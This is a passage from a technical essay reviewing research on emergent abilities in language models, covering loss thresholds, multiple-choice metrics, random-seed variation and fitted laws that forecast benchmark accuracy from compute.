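The formula assumes that the tokens of an answer are independent and equally likely to be wrong, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. For a single question, independence isn't needed if the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, because the chance of producing the reference answer is then the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. That product is exactly e raised to the negative of the answer's total loss.

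The error comes from using an average loss for a whole test. Suppose *L* × *T* is 0.1 on half the questions and 10 on the other half. The model gets about 90% of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, for an accuracy of 45%. Putting the average of 5.05 into the formula gives 0.6%. A test that mixes easy and hard questions therefore starts to rise earlier than the formula predicts, and rises more gradually.

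Many tests also have the model choose the most probable token at every position rather than sample. A correct token with a probability of 0.6 then comes out every time instead of 60% of the time. This adds a threshold at every token, which the smooth formula leaves out.

A second assumption is that only one answer counts as correct. That is reasonable for an addition problem, but a programming problem has many valid solutions, and a written answer can be phrased in many acceptable ways. The chance of success is then the total probability of all correct answers, which can be far higher than the probability of the reference answer. A model could also become more likely to answer correctly while putting less probability on the reference answer, if the probability of other correct answers rises enough.

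The third assumption is that the irreducible loss is negligible. This holds in arithmetic, where the question determines the answer, but not in ordinary text. At Chinchilla's estimated irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token, even a perfect predictor would reproduce a given 20-token passage only about twice in 10^15 attempts. Subtracting the irreducible loss raises the formula's ceiling to 100%, but the result is then an estimate that assumes the reducible loss on general text matches the loss on the test's answers, rather than the probability of producing that passage.

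### Multiple choice and the wrong options

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict even when single-letter answers remove the problem of long answers. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong options 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The rest goes to text that isn't one of the options. The correct option has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, but gives one of the wrong options 0.05. The loss on the correct answer has dropped from 3.9 to 3.2 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong.

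Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints saved partway through training, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score tracked its training compute at every step from loss to accuracy. The results below are for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

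| Quantity for one question | Operation that produces it | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | the model's direct output | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | raise e to the log-probability | about 90% |
| Right answer's share among the options | divide by the total probability of the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | add up the squared gaps from the truth | about 40% |
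| Accuracy | give 1 if the right option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | lower still |

The first operation leaves the correlations unchanged because they are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores. The big drop in correlation comes at the division, where the wrong options first enter the calculation. Converting shares into right-or-wrong scores then discards more information. A share above one half guarantees a correct answer, and with four options a share below one quarter guarantees a wrong one. In between, the result depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. If the right option has a share of 0.4, the answer is correct when the other three options split the remaining 0.6 evenly, but wrong when one of them gets all of it.

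The same strict ordering of the stages held at least 82% of the time across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarising the correlations.

The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 analysis, but a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast, and the Brier score did not solve that problem. It avoids the artificial step when the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones, but it still depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong options.

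Averaging over many questions doesn't fully help either, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close in probability to the right option, so the shifts don't cancel as random errors would. Predicting accuracy from these probabilities requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that this may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

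On three of the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined in 2022, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together across the smaller models. They diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that same scale. One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

All this evidence concerns correlations on individual questions in models that were already small for 2024. The paper does not forecast a larger model's performance, and it notes that earlier work found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks. Its result explains why a forecast for one multiple-choice test can fail even when the loss forecast it relies on is accurate, but not how large the failure will be.

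### A test with many steps

Small errors should also compound in tasks with several reasoning steps, even if each step is easy to score. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which each step can be checked. It has two halves of 50 questions each. Date questions take five steps and combine Korean holidays and traditional date expressions with a conversion between the solar and lunar calendars. Zodiac questions take up to seven steps and require working out someone's age from clues such as how politely two people address each other, then finding the animal sign of their birth year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared every answer with a worked solution and marked the first wrong step.

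Among 20 models, the weaker ones scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply above a certain amount of training compute. The paper puts this threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, between EXAONE 3.5 32B (average score 1%) and Qwen2.5-14B (8%). That figure looks about ten times too high, because Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion parameters (*N*) and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (*D*), which comes to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule that the paper uses.

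For each step, Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models and used it to predict the results of those five. They report that the predictions were accurate at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. They suggest that the apparent emergence comes from errors accumulating over the steps, and that splitting the task more finely would reveal only linear trends.

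The accumulation of errors can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for the middle steps are also cumulative, each being the share of questions with no mistake so far. If accumulation were the only cause, the straight line should become gradually less accurate from step to step. Zero scores also contribute, since 11 of the 20 models got no Date question completely right. A line through the weaker models therefore stays close to zero and will miss any model that scores well above it.

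In the published results for each step of Date, Qwen2.5-72B reached the last step without a mistake on 15 of the 50 questions and then got 2 of those right. DeepSeek-V3 reached it on 20 and got 16 right. The models were about equally good at the earlier steps, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from the last step, the calendar conversion. The score jumped on Date because some models could do that step and others mostly couldn't.

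On Zodiac, where the last step is a simple division, the success rate at that step rises more gradually, from 1 of 11 for EXAONE 3.5 32B to 6 of 14 for Qwen2.5-14B, 10 of 14 for Qwen2.5-72B and 16 of 16 for GPT-4o. These counts are small, but the difference between Zodiac and Date is large even within a single model. OpenAI's o1-mini completed the last step on all 22 Zodiac questions where it got that far, and on none of the 16 in Date.

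## Whether some abilities appear at a threshold of loss

Scoring that gives partial credit removes many of the sudden jumps in performance that Wei and colleagues collected, but not all of them. If an ability does appear abruptly, pretraining loss is a better measure for locating the threshold than model size or compute, because it also reflects how well the compute was used. A developer who divides compute badly between model size and training data gets a worse model, with a higher loss, for the same compute.

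### Flat scores until a loss of about 2.2

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same tokenizer. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner.

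On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All three models scored no better than guessing on these four until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and their own learning-rate schedules, stayed close to guessing on the same four tests. The largest of those runs used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule.

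The flat stretch on MMLU is unlikely to hide much progress. The test has 14,042 questions, so chance alone moves a score near 25% by only about 0.4 points, and a gain of even two points would have shown. The format can't fully explain it either. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

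They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed a threshold at the same loss as accuracy. A model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, the best possible score for a model that ignores the question. Only scores below 0.75 therefore count as progress, and models reached them only after their loss fell below the threshold.

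Du and colleagues argue that the same mistake affects the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues saw jumps disappear. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than a model that ignores the question would. Because they had to guess how the 2023 paper normalised its scores, their argument casts doubt on the earlier result but doesn't overturn it.

They propose to define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If *η* is the threshold, then

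score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. With the amount of data fixed, the loss depends on model size as L = E + (N₀/N)^a, so the threshold in loss implies a threshold in size:

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/a)

A jump at a certain model size, as in the 2022 charts, would then follow from a jump at a certain loss.

Under this definition, compute can double several times without improving a model's score on a given test. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, each doubling removes 10% of the loss above that level, and a model starts at a loss of 2.4. The first three doublings reduce the loss to 2.21, but the MMLU score stays at 25%. The fourth reduces the loss to 2.16, and the score starts to rise.

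The value 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. The check with continuous scores covered only the two exam benchmarks. GSM8K requires an exactly correct answer after several steps, so accumulated errors could still explain its flat stretch.

### What one training run per size can hide

Two training runs with identical settings can still differ in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Charts of emergent abilities usually show one run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with different seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

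Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. Over the same range, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

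To see how this misleads, suppose that a run either has an ability or lacks it, and that the chance of having it is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model lack the ability when a smaller one had it. Few researchers would guess from four runs that the chance rises evenly with each size.

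Zhao and colleagues did find a true threshold, at a smaller size than a chart with one run per size would suggest. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, whatever its width. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads (parallel units within a layer) when they varied width. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. The runs still fell into two groups when scored by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous measure.

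Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so for MMLU they used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the 80 runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around or above chance. Every run of the larger model scored at or above chance at 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups across runs, but the distribution of training loss had a single peak, so the split could not be seen from training loss alone.

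This jump is different from the one at a loss of 2.2. The low group scored near 0%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, because those models failed to give a valid option, so much of the gap between the groups reflects answer format. Luck also seems a poor explanation for the earlier result, since the three large runs of Du and colleagues all rose above the guessing level at about the same loss. If luck had determined when each model improved, those losses should have differed, although three runs are a small sample.

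### A smooth loss made of many separate skills

The pretraining loss could fall smoothly even if every skill arrived at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction draws on a very large number of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They assume that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the skill of rank *k* helps on a share of predictions

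p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

L − E ∝ n^−α

This is the familiar smooth curve, made of many small steps.

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to *N*. If a skill also needs a minimum number of examples in the training text, the rarest skill learned satisfies D × p(n) = constant, so *n* grows as D^(1/(α+1)). To learn *n* skills, a model therefore needs parameters in proportion to *n* and data in proportion to n^(α+1), so training compute grows as n^(α+2).

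With α = 0.34, the original Chinchilla exponent for parameters, each doubling of compute increases the number of skills the model has by 34% and removes 9.6% of the reducible loss. The new skills are all rarer than the old ones, and the model learns a skill used half as often in the text about 1.7 doublings later. Nearly all the improvement on a test of a single skill would therefore come from one doubling, while scores on a test that draws on skills of very different frequencies would improve gradually.

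Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to check that the mechanism can work. They built 500 small puzzles, where the task in each was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and made some much more common than others. Their networks' overall loss fell smoothly, while the loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common.

Real text gave weaker support. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open models, on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but a theory without separate skills can explain it too. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. They add that some of the sharp drops could be noise, which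 could be checked by training several models of each size with different seeds. More recent work points towards hidden steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average.

The model also predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α, but this prediction fits poorly. The original Chinchilla fit comes close, with 0.28 against a predicted 0.25. The corrected fit gives 0.37 against a predicted 0.26, and the recent fit by Qin and colleagues gives 0.44 against 0.22. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the model to explain why repeated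 text helps less than new text, because more passes over the same corpus don't add any new rare skills.

### Combining skills

A model may have two skills and still fail at a task that needs both. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) analyzes how quickly the ability to combine skills improves as the loss falls.

In one argument, the reducible loss is a measure of misunderstanding. In the sentence "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the councillors. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups incurs one bit of loss, all of it reducible. Because the reducible loss is only part of the total, a small drop in the total can remove a large share of such mistakes.

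In their framework, understanding a passage takes several skills drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions inserted into the text test that understanding, and they assume that the loss on these questions closely tracks the reducible loss on ordinary text. Competence at a skill is the share of questions answered correctly in passages that need it, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Competence at two or more skills together is defined the same way, using only passages that need all of them.

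The proof allows for errors that cluster in the worst possible way, such as on passages that share a skill. Because the skills in each passage are random, even the worst clustering can cause frequent errors on only a small share of skills. Arora and Goyal then join passages in groups of *m*. A joined passage uses *m* times as many skills, and the model is *m* times as likely to make a mistake somewhere in it. If the loss falls to 1/*m* of its old value, the two effects cancel. The guarantee that held for single skills then holds for groups of *m* skills.

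They illustrate this with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which roughly halves the reducible loss. This takes a hundred times the compute, or 6.6 doublings. A model that was competent at single skills is then equally competent at pairs of skills, and after another 6.6 doublings, at groups of four. With the Chinchilla exponent and an optimal split of compute between parameters and data, each doubling increases the size of the groups the model can handle by about 11%, so going from pairs to threes takes 3.8 doublings and going from threes to fours takes 2.7. These rates of improvement are lower bounds, so real models may improve faster.

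With 10,000 basic skills there are about 4 × 10^14 possible groups of four, far more than any training text could contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must therefore be able to combine skills in ways that weren't in its training text. This is the theory's main appeal, but the theory doesn't predict sudden jumps, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

A related account, in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), does predict a threshold. Under this theory, a model that has seen enough text combining skills A and B, and enough combining B and C, can also combine A and C. Small training sets contain few such links. Above a certain compute budget, the links connect most of the skills, so the model becomes able to combine most pairs at about the same time. One doubling of compute near the threshold would then increase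 capability far more than earlier doublings.

### Attempts to foresee the jump

Neither theory can predict when a particular ability will appear unless someone can measure how often the training text uses it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes its score rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and that more fine-tuning examples move this threshold to a still higher loss.

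They describe the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E* − L, 0) + B

where *E** is the loss at which the bend occurs, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope after the bend. They fine-tuned checkpoints with different numbers of examples *D*, fitted E* = k × (log D)^α + c, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. That gives the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

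They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the open 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which had made almost no progress on any of four benchmarks. They then tested the curve against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and all four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. Finally, they removed the best checkpoints to see how early they could still predict the threshold.

| Benchmark | Compute at the threshold, relative to the best model used for fitting | Doublings of warning |
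|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 0.9 |

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly wide. Under the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs about two and a half doublings of training compute to lower its loss that much. The permitted error is therefore at least as large as how far ahead the predictions are made, though several of the predictions had errors much smaller than the limit.

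Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. The Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The method predicted that a larger model in the series would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

Snell and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that the threshold of loss is fixed. With loss measured on the same held-out text, a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different data, began to beat guessing on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. And if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can move the threshold, a model whose loss is still too high to beat guessing may already have much of what the task needs. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already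 there.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a model will learn induction within a single training run. Induction is the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Earlier research had found that a simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the time at which the simpler component formed predicted the order in which they did so almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps ahead. The training loss could rank the runs equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

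Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. The prediction interval contained the true time in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The fixed lead of 975 steps failed when the learning rate or batch size changed. Howe replaced it with a rule that induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the component forms, and this held in all 5 further blind runs. For a model of fixed size, training for 1.19 times as many steps takes about a quarter of a doubling of compute.

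One author ran this very small study on a single consumer graphics card, using two-layer models and artificial languages. He registered his predictions in his own code repository rather than with a third party. The study tested one ability whose precursor was already known, but most abilities that developers worry about have no known precursor to watch. In a language where the simpler component was useful on its own, it formed in all 10 models that were unable to learn induction, and the original rule gave a false alarm every time. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed those false alarms.

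### Telling a threshold in the model from one in the measure

If only the measure has a threshold, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones should improve steadily even while the measured score stays flat. The loss on the task's own answers should also fall smoothly, and a fixed formula should convert that loss into the observed jump in score. If the model itself has a threshold, every continuous score that compares right answers with wrong ones should break at the same pretraining loss. MMLU and C-Eval show such a break in the models of Du and colleagues. A similar test on GSM8K would have to score each step of the working separately.

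Training models with many random seeds at sizes close to the jump would provide stronger evidence. If the scoring rule causes the jump, a continuous score should show a single group of runs whose scores improve gradually with size. Two separate groups would mean individual models either have the ability or lack it, even if the odds of having it change gradually with size. Researchers could also look for a component that forms at the break and check whether the ability disappears without it. Howe did something close to this by training models with only one layer, or on text without repetition, and none of them learned induction.

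Doing the same for MMLU would be possible but would take a lot of compute. The first OpenLLaMA checkpoint to score above chance took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Training eighty seeds at that scale would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

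## Fitted laws that predict benchmark accuracy

A developer planning a large training run may only need to know what score the finished model will get, not why the score rises. Researchers predict this score by fitting curves to the results of smaller runs. A two-stage law predicts a loss from the size of the run, then predicts accuracy from that loss. A direct law predicts accuracy from compute in one step.

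### A two-stage law, step by step

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts the scores of two open models, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B, from a "ladder" of small models with the same architecture and training data. The ladder has four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 runs.

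The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the combined compute of the two target models, which took 1.6 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolate to about 80 and 200 times as much compute, or 6.4 and 7.7 doublings. The target models were also trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, well outside the ladder's range.

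The first stage predicts a task loss instead of the loss on general text. This is the model's loss on the words of the correct answer, in bits per byte. In one question from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The task loss covers only the words of the right ending, in which she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with the same form as the Chinchilla law:

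task loss L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second stage is the link function, an S-shaped curve that converts the task loss into accuracy:

accuracy = f + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here *f* is the accuracy of a very weak model, *f* + *h* is the ceiling, *L₀* is the loss at the midpoint and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The curve's shape comes from Meta's report on Llama 3, which used it to forecast one benchmark.

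The first stage fits five constants to only 16 finished runs. The second can also use checkpoints from partway through training, about 1,400 in all, because checkpoints of different models tend to fall on the same curve. Bhagia and colleagues smoothed these points, dropped the first tenth of each run as too noisy, and added an artificial point with 100% accuracy at zero loss to keep the curve from taking implausible shapes.

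To make a forecast, they put the large model's parameters and tokens into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. The forecast applies to tests in which the software picks the answer with the lowest loss, but not to tests that ask for a letter from A to D. Models usually can't beat guessing on those until they have several billion parameters, so results from a ladder of smaller models show no trend to extend.

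### Errors on each benchmark

The predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. The table gives errors as a percentage of the true value. The second column is the error in predicted task loss for the 7B model, and the third is the error in predicted accuracy when the link function uses the true loss.

| Benchmark | Loss, 7B | Accuracy from true loss, 7B | Full forecast, 7B | Full forecast, 13B |
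|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

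The forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were all within 2 points of the true accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the same method was off by about a sixth of the true score. Some of the error on OpenBookQA is sampling noise, because the benchmark has only 500 questions and a score near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Choosing the loss is part of the difficulty. Because accuracy also depends on the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes them into account. For the 13B model, this reduced the prediction error on ARC-Easy from 11.4% to 6.2% but raised it on MMLU from 0.7% to 20.2%. Using the ordinary loss on C4 web text gave errors of 1.9% on ARC-Easy and 5.0% on MMLU. A forecaster has to choose the loss beforehand, so picking the best one for each benchmark afterwards would make the method look better than it is.

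They suggest that developers can spot unreliable forecasts in advance by checking how much the task loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they left out of the main results as too noisy, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the link function's error. Most of that correlation comes from one of the two noisy benchmarks, Winogrande, where the link function was off by 24%. Without Winogrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so I wouldn't rely much on this check.

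The same ladder also produced forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with more than 200 times the compute of the entire ladder. The errors were larger, but the less noisy benchmarks were again easier to predict.

### Averages and thresholds

Other two-stage laws use the ordinary loss on general text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, gave up on predicting single benchmarks and predicted the average error over 17 of them:

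average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

At a high loss the exponential term almost vanishes, so ε is the error rate of a model that has learned nothing useful. As the loss falls, each further reduction lowers the error by more, which partly makes up for the shrinking reduction in loss from each doubling of compute. The law was tested on models that took 20 times as much compute as the experiments it was fitted to.

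Averaging across benchmarks makes the curve smoother because noise and odd shapes on single benchmarks partly cancel. But a forecast of the average doesn't show which abilities will improve, since the average stays the same if one benchmark rises by 10 points and another falls by 10. A later re-analysis found that many individual tasks didn't follow a predictable curve.

*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) handles thresholds by fitting the link between loss and accuracy only to models that already score above chance. This makes sense because models on the flat part of a curve provide almost no information about how steeply it will rise. But because the method needs models that have already been trained past the threshold, it can extrapolate a rise in accuracy but not predict when it will begin.

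### From compute directly to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. They fitted each benchmark with

−log Q = A / C^α

where *C* is training compute and *Q* is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first correct for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

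*Q* rescales accuracy so that a model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. If the guessing rate is 25%, for example, an accuracy of 70% becomes a *Q* of 0.6. Most of the guessing rates are estimates, made by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

The formula can be written as Q = exp(−A × C^−α), which is the Gompertz curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived from a falling loss per token. The direct law can therefore be seen as a two-stage law with both stages combined. It has two constants to fit, compared with nine for the ladder method.

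Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Three quarters of the training tokens came from general web text, and the rest was code and mathematics. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, or 2.7 doublings.

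They compared it with a broken power law, a more flexible curve that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). On a plot with logarithmic axes, an ordinary power law is a straight line, and a broken one is a series of straight segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, it has six constants. The simple law had a mean error of 2.0 percentage points on the larger models, compared with 2.5 for the broken one. Its advantage was narrow, since each law was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. Both were least accurate on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where the simple law's error was 5.6 points and the broken law's was 8.1.

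Under the simple law, enough compute would bring accuracy to 100%. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, so Krajewski and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the ceiling. This version put HellaSwag's ceiling at 91% and reduced the error on that benchmark from 3.0 points to 0.8. It also put the ceiling for WebQS, a test of factual questions, at 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be right. None of the models used for the fit came close to a perfect score on WebQS, so there was no data near the point where the curve would level off. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate for the same reason.

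Two extensions cover choices that total compute leaves out. The first replaces A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, so that it can deal with models trained on more or fewer tokens per parameter. Its mean error was 1.8 points on runs that were larger or had a higher ratio of tokens to parameters than those used for the fit. The second predicts pass@k on programming problems from both training compute and the number of attempts:

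log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, extra attempts reduced −log Q faster in models trained with more compute. The mean error on held-out results was 2.8 points.

### What one doubling adds

In the direct law, each doubling of compute multiplies −log Q by 2^−α. The column headings in the published table of coefficients don't match the formula. If the headings are taken literally, the coefficients give every model a perfect score. The coefficients make sense if the column headed "alpha" contains ln A and the column headed "A" contains e^−α. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP, this reading gives 77% on ARC-Easy and 55% on GSM8K, close to the averages of roughly 78% and 58% implied by the errors published for the larger models.

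On this reading, α is 0.184 for ARC-Easy and 0.373 for GSM8K, so each doubling of training compute reduces −log Q by 12% on ARC-Easy and 23% on GSM8K. Reducible loss on general text falls at about the same rate as −log Q on ARC-Easy.

| Compute before doubling (FLOP) | ARC-Easy accuracy | Points added | GSM8K accuracy | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 65% | 3.0 | 16% | 8.3 |
| 10^22 | 75% | 2.5 | 46% | 8.9 |
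| 10^23 | 82% | 1.9 | 72% | 5.6 |

The last row extends the curves beyond the largest run, which used 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, a doubling adds three and a half times as many points on GSM8K as on ARC-Easy for the same models.

These gains can also be used to convert the forecast errors into doublings of compute. The 5.6-point error on GSM8K is equivalent to about 0.6 doublings, and the 1.9-point error on ARC-Easy is equivalent to about 0.75. Measured this way, GSM8K is slightly easier to predict than ARC-Easy, although its error is much larger in points.

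The coefficients apply only to models trained on the kind of data used in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone, with budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and these stayed at chance on the code and maths benchmarks. For models whose training data included code and maths, the fitted curve predicts 39% on GSM8K with the same compute.

### Whether two stages compound errors

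Krajewski and colleagues also fitted two-stage laws to their runs, which predict the loss on the correct answer from compute and then predict accuracy from that loss, using either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. On the larger models, both did much worse than the direct law, with a mean error of 4.4 points for the straight line and 4.7 for the S-shaped curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. They attribute this to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

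They describe the figures in this comparison as averages over all benchmarks, but the averages for the two direct laws match those of five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. They also state that the two-stage laws often fit the data used for fitting better than the direct ones do. On average they fit it worse. The S-shaped two-stage law explains 97.4% of the variation in that data, while the direct law explains 98.6%. Some of the two-stage laws' disadvantage was therefore present before any extrapolation.

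Compounding is also not inevitable. The error of a two-stage forecast is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy predicted from the forecast loss − accuracy predicted from the true loss) + (accuracy predicted from the true loss − true accuracy)

The first part of the forecast error comes from the error in the loss, and its size depends on how steep the link function is at that loss. Suppose accuracy rises from 25% to 100% along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 1 bit per byte and a steepness of 5. An error of 0.05 bits per byte in the loss changes the forecast by about 4.7 points at the midpoint, but by less than 1 point at a loss of 0.4 bits per byte. The second part comes from error in the link function itself. The two parts add up if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they don't.

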